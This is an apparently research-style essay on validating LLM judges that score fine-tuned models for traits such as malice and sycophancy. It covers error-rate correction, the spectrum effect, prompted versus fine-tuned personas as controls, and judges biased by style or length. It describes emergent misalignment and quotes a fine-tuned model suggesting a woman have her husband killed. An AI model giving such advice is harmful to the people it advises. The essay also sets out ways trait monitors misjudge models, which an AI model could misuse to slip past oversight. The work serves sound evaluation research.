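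That result assumes that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the response truly shows the trait. The assumption fails if, for instance, the judge reacts to swearing and one set of responses contains more of it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style can also affect verdicts, and suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. The assumption is particularly risky when a team uses one set of error rates for two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that doing so can even reverse the result of the comparison.

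A team with no labels can try to infer the error rates from disagreements among several judges, using the method in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026). The method requires the judges' errors to be independent given the true label and the observed features of each task. Two judges that both mistake profanity for malice could easily violate this assumption. When independence is doubtful and a team can collect human labels, the paper recommends methods that use them.

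### When the judge is weak

Critics object that correction is least precise when the judge is least accurate. The Rogan–Gladen variance is proportional to 1/*J*², so a standard error of 2 points in the observed rate becomes 2.5 points when *J* is 0.8 and 10 points when *J* is 0.2. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by the epidemiologist Greiner, which showed that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. This can happen when correction removes only a small bias but adds a lot of noise.

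This happened when Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw verdicts gave the right order in 86 of 100 random splits of the data, but the corrected estimates did so in only 46. When the researchers used 40% of the data for labels instead of 10%, the corrected estimates gave the right order in 75 splits, compared with 61 for the raw verdicts. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw verdicts never gave the right order, but the corrected estimates did in 37 splits. Correction therefore helps when the judge's bias is large enough to change the ranking and there are enough labels to measure it.

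Supporters reply that the interval is wider because the true rate is uncertain. If nobody knows whether a judge's false-alarm rate is 5% or 15%, an observed trait rate of 18% is compatible with very different true rates, and a narrow interval around 18% would understate that uncertainty. The reply is convincing when the tester has only ready-made controls, because they don't directly measure how often the fine-tuned model shows the trait.

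This argument is less convincing when people have labelled a random sample of the model's responses. If the Rogan–Gladen interval is then wider than the one from the labels alone, the extra width comes from the method. PPI++ largely avoids this by giving a poor judge less weight, so in large samples its estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone. If the judge is close to chance, its weight falls to nearly zero and the result is essentially a small human evaluation.

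## Whether prompted personas and base models can stand in for fine-tuned models

A trait judge scores only text, so it could not distinguish a model prompted with an evil persona from a model fine-tuned on malicious data if both gave the same answer to the same question. The dispute over stand-ins is about how much the two models' answers differ in practice, and whether the differences affect judges' scores.

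A tester can write the persona for a prompted positive in a minute, while a fine-tuned positive requires training data, computing time and a way to check that the training worked. The tester also knows which trait the persona should show, and can give the persona to the same base model that the team fine-tuned, so that the controls share that model's vocabulary and habits.

Prompting a persona works in principle for any trait, but some models refuse. Zeng and colleagues tried to collect evil answers from gpt-oss-20b and got none, because the model refused whenever the system prompt contained the word "evil". They had to extract their steering vector from a fine-tuned variant instead. A vaguer prompt might have avoided the refusals, but it would have been less clear which trait the answers showed. Developers most need a reliable judge for harmful traits, which are also the traits that safety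 training makes models less likely to act out.

### Overacting and other giveaways

A model prompted with a persona may announce it, overact, or use stock phrases that a fine-tuned model wouldn't. Announcements are the easiest of these to prevent. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compared prompted, steered and fine-tuned personas, and its persona prompt included an instruction not to disclose the traits or comment on them.

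Overacting is harder to prevent and seems to vary between models. Maiya and colleagues had the informal impression that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B exaggerated their prompted personas more than Gemma 3 4B did. A judge that passes a test on exaggerated villains might still miss a model that gives subtly harmful advice.

But fine-tuned models can overact too. In one example from the same paper, a user who has had enough of their husband asks what to do. A version of GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code suggested having him killed and described this as self-care. A Llama model that Maiya and colleagues trained to be malicious asked what felt most suffocating about the marriage and whether there was any real reason to continue it. Almost any judge would catch the first answer, and a prompted villain could fairly stand in for the model that gave it. The second answer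 could pass for ordinary sympathy. Maiya and colleagues present the contrast as anecdotal, but it shows that the right positive control depends on what kind of malice the fine-tuning produces, which a tester may not know in advance.

### The spectrum effect

Medical researchers now call the problem of testing on obvious cases the spectrum effect, or spectrum bias. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a diagnostic test can look better at both confirming and ruling out a disease than it really is if the study doesn't include a broad enough range of sick and healthy people. One of their examples was the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test for cancer that had raised early hopes and then disappointed.

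Suppose a judge's score is a response's true trait level plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, and the tester flags every response that scores 50 or more. If the positives have a trait level of 90 and the negatives a level of 5, the judge makes almost no mistakes, and Youden's *J* rounds to 1.00. If the positives are mildly malicious responses at 60 and the negatives are harmless but abrasive ones at 40, the tester using the same judge flags 84% of the positives and 16% of the negatives, and *J* falls to 0.68.

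This also undermines attempts to correct the judge's scores. If a fine-tuned model gave the mildly malicious kind of response 20% of the time and the abrasive kind otherwise, the judge would flag about 30% of its responses. A tester who measured the error rates on the flagrant controls would believe the judge was perfect and leave the 30% uncorrected.

In Bigelow's laboratory study of police drug examinations, for example, examiners tried to tell who had taken a drug. For every drug given at more than one dose, they were less accurate with people given the lower dose. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* points out that the accuracy figures highlighted in the study came from people who had taken three or six times the usual prescribed dose.

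The human checks of trait judges often have the same weakness. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* and Izawa and colleagues both had people compare responses from opposite ends of the judge's scale. *Tracing Persona Vectors* also tested a judge on four kinds of evil proposed by the psychologist Roy Baumeister. The judge's average F1 score was 0.82, a measure that combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. It agreed perfectly with people on sadism but missed more cases of idealism, in which someone does harm for a supposedly good cause. The spectrum effect would produce this pattern if cruelty is more obvious in text than misguided idealism, though the kinds of evil may differ in other ways too.

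The effect can also help the judge. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity but higher specificity where the disease is rare. A judge developed on suspicious-looking responses might similarly raise fewer false alarms on an ordinary model. With prompted controls, however, the negatives usually come from a polite base model, so they are already about as easy as negatives can be.

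The spectrum effect is not always large. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* combined nine studies, four of which included people not suspected of having the disease. Excluding those four did not materially change the estimated accuracy. The estimated sensitivity in the remaining five was 80%, with a confidence interval from 59% to 92%, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. This result is a reason to measure the spectrum effect for a given judge rather than assume it is serious.

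*Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* illustrates this effect with antibody results from a random sample of the population. It recalculates the tests' accuracy after removing the 241 intermediate results, leaving 615 clear-cut ones. A tester with human ratings across the whole range can measure the effect in a trait judge the same way. If *J* is much higher without the middle of the range, a result from flagrant personas is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on mildly affected models.

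A high accuracy on flagrant cases is still valid for those cases, but applying it to milder ones is a mistake. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that some researchers prefer the word "effect" to "bias" because an estimate from a narrow range of patients is valid for that range. A tester can guard against the mistake by reporting sensitivity separately for flagrant and mild responses. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* describes similar recommendations to report how a medical test's accuracy varies between groups of patients.

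### Trained and prompted personas side by side

Maiya and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of the ways to give a model a character. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, sycophantic, loving and malicious ones. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions in character, and the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to prefer those answers to their own. Each model then wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations with itself in character, and the researchers trained it on those too.

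To test how firmly the characters held, the researchers asked each model 500 questions and added one of eight instructions to drop the persona, such as an order to respond naturally and not role-play. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the reply. Prompted models often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Steered Llama and Gemma models kept their personas much better, but steered Qwen models did poorly. The fine-tuned models were the most recognisable on average.

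In another test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary voice, the user asked to hear more, and a fine-tuned model wrote the second reply. The classifier's F1 scores for the second reply were 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the training on reflections and self-conversations, they were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84. This test shows that the extra training helped, but it included no prompted models and so can't show whether fine-tuning works better than prompting.

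A prompted persona's fragility is mainly a problem for judge tests that use long or hostile conversations. If a model prompted to be sycophantic stops flattering when a simulated user challenges it, the transcript is a poor positive control, and a judge that gives it a low sycophancy score may be right. The problem rarely arises when each test is a single ordinary question.

Maiya and colleagues also had GLM 4.5 Air choose the more coherent of two responses, given the intended persona. They kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the responses. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model won, with standard errors.

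| Model | Against prompting | Against steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.2% ± 4.2 | 78.4% ± 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% ± 4.4 | 94.4% ± 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.5% ± 6.2 | 82.1% ± 6.8 |

A language model could easily see the difference between prompted and fine-tuned responses from Llama and Qwen. For Gemma, the win rate of 56.5% is only about one standard error above an even split, which fits the impression that Gemma exaggerated its prompted personas less. However, the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the answers that the fine-tuned models learned from, so it may have preferred text like its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as evaluators may introduce bias and circularity, and suggest repeating the comparison with human raters and other judges. Win rates also don't show how large the differences were, or whether they would change a trait score.

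### Training with human examples

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Facebook posts by people with known scores on the Big Five personality traits to train small models to imitate people high or low in each trait. They used those models to guide a larger one in producing 100,000 short dialogues. They fine-tuned two Llama 3 models on the dialogues, either by ordinary supervised training or by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one response to another.

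Li and colleagues report that trained models expressed the traits more strongly than prompted ones, but the gap was small in the 70-billion-parameter model. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, models meant to be high in a trait averaged 5.0 with either method. Those meant to be low averaged 1.6 with a simple prompt, 1.3 with supervised training and 1.4 with preference training. The trained models also received a prompt stating the trait and its level, so the comparison is between prompting alone and prompting plus training.

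A longer prompt that listed adjectives for each trait did even better, with averages of 5.0 and 1.0. Li and colleagues set this result aside because many of the adjectives also appear in the questionnaire. Their caution is sensible and applies equally to Bloom's controls, in which the persona and the judge shared a description.

The models' free responses are closer to what a trait judge reads. In the models' replies to new social situations, a classifier recognised the intended trait about as well after supervised training as after prompting, and better after preference training. So the difference between prompted and fine-tuned text depends on the kind of fine-tuning, even within one study.

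Li and colleagues also had two graduate students compare 200 of the dataset's responses with responses from a prompted model. On average, the students found the dataset's response more expressive of the trait in 50.3% of pairs and the prompted one more expressive in 10.0%, with the rest tied. They found the dataset's response more realistic in 47.8% of pairs and the prompted one more realistic in 10.0%. The prompted model therefore seemed less realistic without being more expressive, so simple overacting doesn't seem to explain the result. But the dataset's responses came from the guided model that wrote the training data, so the result doesn't show how readers would rate the fine-tuned models.

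Prompting also didn't separate traits cleanly. Across the questionnaire results, the correlation between openness and extraversion was 0.73 for prompted models and 0.17 in a large human sample. If an extraverted persona is also unusually open to new ideas, a judge that confuses the two traits will pass the control. Fine-tuning didn't reliably solve this. The correlation was 0.57 after supervised training and 0.77 after preference training.

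One of the weaker methods in the study could be useful for making milder positive controls. Li and colleagues showed the 70-billion-parameter model ten example dialogues without naming the trait, which should make the model less likely to announce it. Its questionnaire scores averaged 4.1 for high levels of a trait and 2.2 for low ones. A tester would still have to check that the model's replies were mild, not just its questionnaire answers.

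### When judges recognise the prompted model more easily

A more recent comparison, *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (Krabbe and Shi, 2026), suggests the opposite. Krabbe and Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct on forum posts and dialogues labelled with Myers–Briggs types, which divide people along four dimensions, such as introverted or extraverted. They then prompted the original and fine-tuned models to play particular types in three situations: choosing who should lead a meeting, distributing medical supplies after a disaster, and arguing about masks in a supermarket. Each model produced 225 dialogues between two characters, and three judge models tried to identify the characters' types.

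The judges' consensus matched the intended side of a dimension 70% of the time for the original Ministral model and 58% to 60% for its two fine-tuned versions, averaged over the four dimensions. For Qwen, the figures were 66% for the original model and 60% to 61% for the fine-tuned versions. Nearly all the differences on individual dimensions were statistically significant.

Krabbe and Shi conclude that their fine-tuning didn't improve role-playing. This is plausible given the training data, because a forum post may reveal little about its author's type and the labels on the dialogues came from another model. But the same figures could arise if the fine-tuned models expressed their types just as strongly but in ways the judges were worse at recognising. In that case, a test with prompted personas would overestimate how well the judges work on fine-tuned models.

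The study can't distinguish these explanations, because no humans rated the dialogues. The judges also disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.02 to 0.69 for their final labels. It was lowest on the sensing–intuition dimension, even for the original models, so those labels are weak evidence about either kind of model.

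### Using released models as positive controls

A team that wants fine-tuned positives may not need to train them. Maiya and colleagues have published their training data and all 33 combinations of model and persona, although they restrict access to the riskier ones. To test a sycophancy judge, a tester could download the sycophantic version of Llama 3.1 8B, ask it the questions planned for the real comparison, and mix its answers with those of the original Llama. As with prompted controls, the tester should blind the judge and have people check a sample.

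The released models might also provide milder positives. Each consists of the original model and an adapter, a small set of extra weights that holds what the training changed. The output of an adapted layer is

*h* = *W*₀*x* + *s*·(α/*r*)·*BAx*

where *x* is the layer's input, *W*₀ contains the original weights, *B* and *A* are the adapter's weights, and α and *r* are constants from training. The extra factor *s* is normally 1. Setting it to 0 gives the original model, and a tester could try values in between to produce weaker versions of the persona. As with steering strengths, human readers would have to rate the results.

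Released fine-tuned models used as positive controls can also be identifiable by features other than the intended trait. All of these models learned from GLM 4.5 Air, and a judge might recognise its style. Training for one trait also changed others. In a test of which traits the models preferred to adopt, the malicious Llama became more argumentative and less remorseful. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, perhaps because its training encouraged subtly wrong answers. A malice judge could therefore distinguish this model from the original by its argumentativeness or factual mistakes.

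The other personas help rule this out because they had the same teacher and kind of training. A malice judge should score the malicious Llama well above the sarcastic one, which mocks its users without trying to harm them. If it scores both high, it is probably reacting to the tone.

The models all have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers designed their characters to be distinctive. A large model that became slightly more flattering as a side effect of training on customer-service data might look different from these models. Released models are still better positive controls than prompted ones for testing judges of fine-tuned characters, but a team should add a positive control made with its own base model and type of training when it can.

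### Fine-tuned negatives

A base model is a poor negative control if it already has the trait, as Gupta and colleagues found with self-promotion. In Li and colleagues' self-rating results, the unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 4.6 out of 5 for agreeableness and 4.4 for both openness and conscientiousness, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored between 3.0 and 3.1 on all five traits. Self-ratings are weak evidence about behaviour, but these show why a tester shouldn't assume that a base model is neutral or that two models from the same family start with the same trait levels.

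A base model without the trait is an imperfect negative control because it lacks the side effects of fine-tuning. In Krabbe and Shi's study, a fine-tuned model's character criticised someone sharply and then signed off with "Love you lots!", a phrase better suited to social media than to work. A judge could count the criticism as evidence of a thinking type and the farewell as evidence of a feeling type. Fine-tuning also changed Qwen's vocabulary, raising its share of distinct two-word sequences from 43% to about 55%. A judge that reacts to such changes would look accurate on the base model but raise false alarms on fine-tuned models.

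The alternative is to fine-tune the base model on data with the same format but without the trait. For Grant and colleagues' experiment, the data could be 4,681 harmless answers to the same questions, similar in length to the malicious ones and used with the same training settings. The resulting model would have learned the format and had the same amount of training, but none of its fine-tuning examples would have been malicious.

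Betley and colleagues included controls of this kind in their 2025 experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They trained their main models to answer coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They trained one control model on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The second control is especially useful for testing a judge because its training data contain the same flaws without the deception.

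Trait-free models can be used to test how often a judge raises false alarms, but not how often it misses malicious responses. If the judge flags none of 200 independent responses from a trait-free model, its false-alarm rate on that model is probably below 1.5%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

A model can also acquire the trait from training data that don't contain it. The Llama model trained on encyclopedic answers with added swearing actually became somewhat worse, and the judge also rated it worse. When a fine-tuned negative control scores higher than the base model, people should read the flagged responses without knowing which model wrote them. If they find the trait, the training caused it. Otherwise the judge is reacting to something else that the training changed, and it may react more strongly to that change in one of the team's models than in the other.

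### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these comparisons shows whether a judge makes different errors on prompted and fine-tuned text with the same trait level, because Maiya and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Krabbe and Shi all let the trait level vary along with the method. An experiment that held the trait level constant would have four steps.

1. Collect answers to the same questions from personas prompted at several strengths and from several fine-tuned models.
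2. Have two separate panels of readers rate how strongly each answer shows the trait, without knowing where it came from.
3. Use the first panel's ratings to pair each fine-tuned answer with a prompted answer to the same question at about the same level.
4. Have the judge score both answers, subtract the second panel's ratings from the judge's scores, and compare the average errors.

The second panel may look like a luxury, but without it the experiment could find a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose the fine-tuned answers have an average trait level of 30 and the prompted ones 85, and the tester pairs two answers that the first panel rated 60. The fine-tuned answer is unusually high for its group, so the readers have probably overrated it, and the prompted answer is unusually low, so they have probably underrated it. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.75, the expected true levels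 are

30 + 0.75 × (60 − 30) = 52.5 and 85 + 0.75 × (60 − 85) = 66.25.

A perfect judge would score the prompted answer almost 14 points higher, and the tester might conclude that the judge was biased. The second panel's ratings would show the same gap on average, so subtracting them from the judge's scores removes the problem. Choosing persona strengths that give the two groups similar averages also reduces it.

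Feng and colleagues had experts rate 200 responses, which shows that the rating work is feasible, but the matching experiment would need more rated responses. If the difference between the judge's score and the readers' score has a standard deviation of 12 points, about 250 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in average error, and about 90 would be enough for a 5-point difference.

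The tester should also compare the errors at each trait level. A judge might score flagrant answers from both sources equally accurately but underrate mild ones from fine-tuned models. The same design works for negative controls if the tester pairs answers that readers rate equally low, one from the base model and one from a fine-tuned model without the trait.

Maiya and colleagues' release would be a good place to start, because the same written description of each persona can serve both as a prompt and as the basis of a fine-tuned model. If the judge's errors on the two were nearly equal for several traits and models, testers could rely on prompted personas for similar comparisons; otherwise, they would know how much to discount a pass on prompted controls. Readers might also find hardly any answers to pair, because the prompted ones all showed the trait flagrantly and the fine-tuned ones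 all showed it mildly. Prompted personas would then be unsuitable as stand-ins, however accurately the judge scored them.

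## Whether the judge errs equally on both models

If the judge scores both models too high by the same amount, the error cancels when the tester subtracts one model's average score from the other's. It doesn't cancel if the judge is five points too high on one model and ten on the other. Epidemiologists call an error *non-differential* if it is the same in both groups and *differential* if it isn't. Non-differential error shrinks a true gap, but differential error can also widen the gap, reverse it, or create one between two models that show the trait equally often.

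If the judge's error rates are the same on both models, testers can measure them once and reuse them. Measuring them separately for each model takes twice as many human labels. The dispute is about whether fine-tuning changes a model's responses so much that reusing the rates is unsafe.

### A gap made entirely by the judge

Suppose models 1 and 2 each give malicious responses 10% of the time. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 on both. It wrongly flags 10% of model 1's harmless responses but 15% of model 2's, perhaps because model 2 swears more, so its specificity is 0.90 on one and 0.85 on the other. The observed rates are

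model 1: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18.0%

model 2: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22.5%

Model 2 looks 4.5 points worse, and scoring more responses would only make this false gap look more certain. Correcting both rates with model 1's error rates widens the gap to 5.6 points. Model 1's corrected rate is 10%, which is right, but model 2's is (0.225 − 0.10)/0.80, or 15.6%.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, splits an observed gap into a true part and a part due to the judge. With θ₁ and θ₂ for the true rates and *J*₁ for Youden's *J* on model 1,

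observed gap = *J*₁(θ₂ − θ₁) + θ₂ × (difference in sensitivity) + (1 − θ₂) × (difference in false-alarm rate)

where each difference is the value for model 2 minus the value for model 1. For a rare trait, the false alarms matter most. In the example, a 5-point difference in false-alarm rates adds 4.5 points to the gap, while a 5-point difference in sensitivity would add only 0.5.

Ruling out such a difference takes many labels. If people label *n* trait-free responses from each model and the judge's specificity is near 0.90, the 95% interval for the difference in specificity extends

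1.96 × √(2 × 0.90 × 0.10 / *n*)

on either side of the estimate. This equals 5 points when *n* is about 277. Even then, the interval excludes a 5-point difference only if the two estimates are practically equal. For an 80% chance of excluding it when the specificities really are the same, the tester would need about 757 trait-free responses per model. Grant and colleagues' protocol produces 200 responses per model in total.

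An existing anchor set can't replace these labels. Li points out that rescoring the same responses shows whether the judge has changed, but can't reveal errors it makes only on a new model's responses.

### Fiedler's test with exam questions

Fiedler proposes measuring the problem with Δ*J*, the difference between the judge's *J* on the two models. In simulations with a true gap of 5 points, *J* was 0.3 on the first model and equal or higher on the second. As Δ*J* rose from zero, Rogan–Gladen estimates that used one model's error rates for both became steadily more biased, and at a Δ*J* of 0.3 they were further from the truth than the raw verdicts. PPI++, the weighted form of prediction-powered inference, used separate labels for each model and remained comparatively stable.

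Fiedler then used real answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Each judge read the models' reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and assessed whether the answer was correct. The answer key gives the true gap between the models, and Fiedler used the labels from a random third of the questions to estimate each judge's errors. Because the judges assessed correctness rather than a trait, the results may not carry over to malice or sycophancy.

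The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. The shared correction used error rates from Qwen's answers only. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, and the separate Rogan–Gladen correction used twice as many.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
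| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The problem was clear from the diagnostic, since *J* was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Most of the difference in *J* came from sensitivity, as Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. Fiedler instead emphasises the low specificity on Gemma's answers.

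PPI++ got the sign of the difference right but overestimated its size, probably because the split happened to favour Gemma on the labelled questions. The published error rates are consistent with 193 correct answers from Gemma and 163 from Qwen on those 239 questions, a lead of 12.6 points. PPI++ relies mostly on the labels when the judge is this poor, so it largely reproduced that lead.

Mathematics is the more worrying case because the diagnostic showed no clear problem. *J* was 0.40 on Gemma and 0.52 on Qwen, and the interval for Δ*J* included zero, yet the shared correction put Qwen ahead with high confidence when the models were practically tied. The interval was too wide to rule out a harmful difference. Comparing the sensitivities alone would have flagged the problem, since they differed by 6 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 9.9.

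Δ*J* can also miss a problem when differences in sensitivity and specificity offset each other. Mistral Large's specificity on engineering questions was 16 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen, while its sensitivity was 5.5 points higher. The interval for Δ*J* again included zero, but the shared correction turned Gemma's true lead of 1.2 points into one of 20.8. Testers should therefore compare the two measures separately. Fiedler recommends reporting both, and uses Δ*J* to flag problems, not to rule them out.

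### New versions of coding agents

Fiedler compared models from different companies, but fine-tuned models often share a base. Li compared more closely related systems, old and new versions of coding agents. Three judges read 250 software problems and the code changes that 35 agents had proposed, and predicted whether each change solved the problem. Li checked the predictions against the software's own tests.

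GPT-6 Sol wrongly accepted between 2% and 69% of the failed changes, depending on which agent had written them. All three judges wrongly accepted failed changes more often when the agent was more capable, even on the same problems. For 20 pairs of old and new versions, the score gap calculated from raw verdicts was off by 3.8 points on average. When Li corrected the new version's score with error rates from the old one, the average error rose to 19.5 points.

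The correction made the estimates so much worse because two errors had been partly cancelling each other. The judges' bias toward the new versions added 6.8 points on average, but the judges also understated the real improvements, so the net overstatement was only 2.8 points. The correction removed the understatement but divided the added points by *J*, which was only about 0.2 to 0.4 for these judges, making that bias about 2.5 to 5 times larger.

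The judges still ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, and they never reported a significant decline where there was a significant improvement. Their main fault was overconfidence. For example, one change to Claude Sonnet 4.5's set-up lowered the share of solved problems by 0.4 points, but two judges reported significant gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

Software tests make mistakes too, and independent human review of the code was still pending. It is also uncertain whether the pattern extends to traits. Two models fine-tuned from the same base may be closer in capability than two generations of agents, although Maiya and colleagues' malicious Llama lost 13.5 points on a knowledge test. Harmfulness is closer to a trait than working code is, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels to show that safety judges validated on one model's outputs did worse on those of other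 models.

Li recommends having people label current outputs from both versions on the same tasks. This avoids relying on error rates measured elsewhere, but the judge may then add little. With 80 labelled tasks, including the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5%.

### Several judges with the same ranking

Grant and colleagues provide the best evidence that differential error need not invalidate a trait comparison. They had four judge models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B) score the same 3,200 responses, 200 from each of 16 experimental conditions. The judges' average scores for the conditions correlated at 0.991 to 0.997. The judges differed mainly by offsets of up to 11.2 points, and GPT-4.1-mini was the most lenient.

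In a larger check, Llama-3.3-70B rescored 192,000 responses. GPT-4.1-mini had found significant differences between 5,005 pairs of conditions. Llama agreed on the direction in 4,984 of them and significantly reversed none. If GPT-4.1-mini had a large bias that Llama didn't share, such as mistaking one model's style for malice, some of these orderings should have changed.

This is much better evidence for large gaps than for small ones. The pairs had to differ at p < 0.01 to be counted, so if each average has a standard error of 2.0, the gap had to be at least 7 points. The 1.7 points between the two defences would not have qualified. Grant and colleagues also recalculated 97 signed effects and selections that depended on the judge, and 91 kept their sign or value. Most of the other six were differences of about two points or less.

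The size of a gap between two models is less reliable than its direction. On evil, the Llama judge's average scores were typically 8.3 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini's, but up to 31.9 points higher for conditions with intermediate levels of the trait. At least one of the judges must therefore err by different amounts on different conditions. If one model had the typical offset and another the largest, the gap between them would change by almost 24 points with the choice of judge. The two judges can still rank the models in the same order if their scores both rise with the trait, even along different curves.

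Agreement between judges also can't rule out an error that they share. In Fiedler's biology test, the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers. It put Qwen ahead by 11.5 points, Mistral Large put Qwen ahead by 12.7, and both were wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges agreed with one another more than with human labels on all seven sets of graded scores. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) suggests that models may agree because they inherited similar habits from shared training pipelines.

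Fixed cut-offs are particularly sensitive to offsets in a judge's scores. Suppose 40% of model 1's responses score 45 and the rest score 0, while 20% of model 2's score 90 and the rest score 0. Both models average 18. With a cut-off of 50, the judge flags none of model 1's responses and 20% of model 2's. A second judge that adds 10 points to every score would still give the models equal averages, but it would flag 40% of model 1's responses and 20% of model 2's. The ranking by share of flagged responses reverses even though the offset is the same for both models.

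One of Grant and colleagues' checks used fixed thresholds, and its result changed for this reason when Llama replaced GPT-4.1-mini. A tester who needs a threshold can set it separately for each judge, for example at a score that only 2% of the negative controls exceed. The tester can then check whether the ranking stays the same at slightly higher and lower thresholds.

### Length and formatting

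A judge can err differently on two models only if their responses differ in a way that affects the judge. Length is an obvious candidate, because a model fine-tuned on short answers tends to give short answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five judges 50 pairs of answers, each pairing an answer with a padded version about 2.8 times as long. The bias score, the share of choices for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

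*Reliability without Validity* found hardly any length bias, but it used ordinary benchmark answers and a different measure. Both studies looked at judgments of which answer is better, so neither shows whether longer answers get higher malice scores.

To test whether response length affects the judge's scores, the tester can add harmless padding to a sample of responses from each model and have the judge score both versions with the actual rubric. If padding changes the average score and one model writes longer responses, length affects the gap between their scores. The tester can then compare only responses of similar length, although this could discard real differences if a model is more malicious when it writes more.

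Formatting had larger effects in Soumik's experiment. Given the same content in plain prose and with markdown headings and lists, four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, had a score of +0.10. Two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, so readability explains only part of the judges' preference.

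Style also affects judges of harmful content. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) had a language model rewrite responses as news, stories or bullet points, which hardly changed human judgements but did change the judges' error rates. The storytelling style made some judges more likely to miss unsafe responses. *Style Over Substance* (2026) found that adding one decorative sentence could change 8% to 20% of some judges' verdicts, and that weaknesses varied by judge.

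One control is to put both models' responses into the same style, score them again and report how much the gap between their scores changes. Simple programs can remove markdown or convert capital letters to lower case without changing the words. A language model can standardise more, but it might soften the malice, so people should check that the rewritten responses show the trait as strongly as the originals. If the gap falls from 8 points to 3 and readers find no change in malice, the judge was probably reacting to style.

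### Lost coherence

Word salad can score 0 for evil, so it can make a model look safer. Suppose a fifth of a model's responses are word salad that scores 0, and the rest average 40. The model's overall average is then 32. A second model with no word salad, whose responses are as evil as the first model's coherent ones, would average 40. The 8-point gap would come entirely from the word salad.

The usual control is to remove responses with low coherence scores, but judges disagree about which responses those are. GPT-4.1-mini scored 3.8% of responses from the evil experiments below 50 for coherence, and Llama scored 9.1% of the same responses below 50. Grant and colleagues' rankings changed little when they kept only responses with coherence of at least 50, 70 or 85. At least 99.1% of the orderings stayed the same, and none reversed significantly.

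Individual averages moved much more, with one condition's evil score changing by 43.5 points at a threshold of 85. Strict filtering can also remove the trait along with the broken text. On the question about conflicts between groups, the worst responses from the steering-defended and prompting-defended models both scored 90 for evil, but the steering-defended model's response scored 65 for coherence and the other scored 89. Both were readable, yet a coherence threshold of 70 would have discarded only the steering-defended model's response.

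It therefore makes sense to use the same coherence judge for both models, with a threshold low enough to remove only collapsed text. The tester should report each model's average with and without the filter, and the share of responses the filter removed. If one model loses far more responses than the other, people should read the discarded ones before the team relies on the gap between the filtered averages.

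### Kinship with the judge

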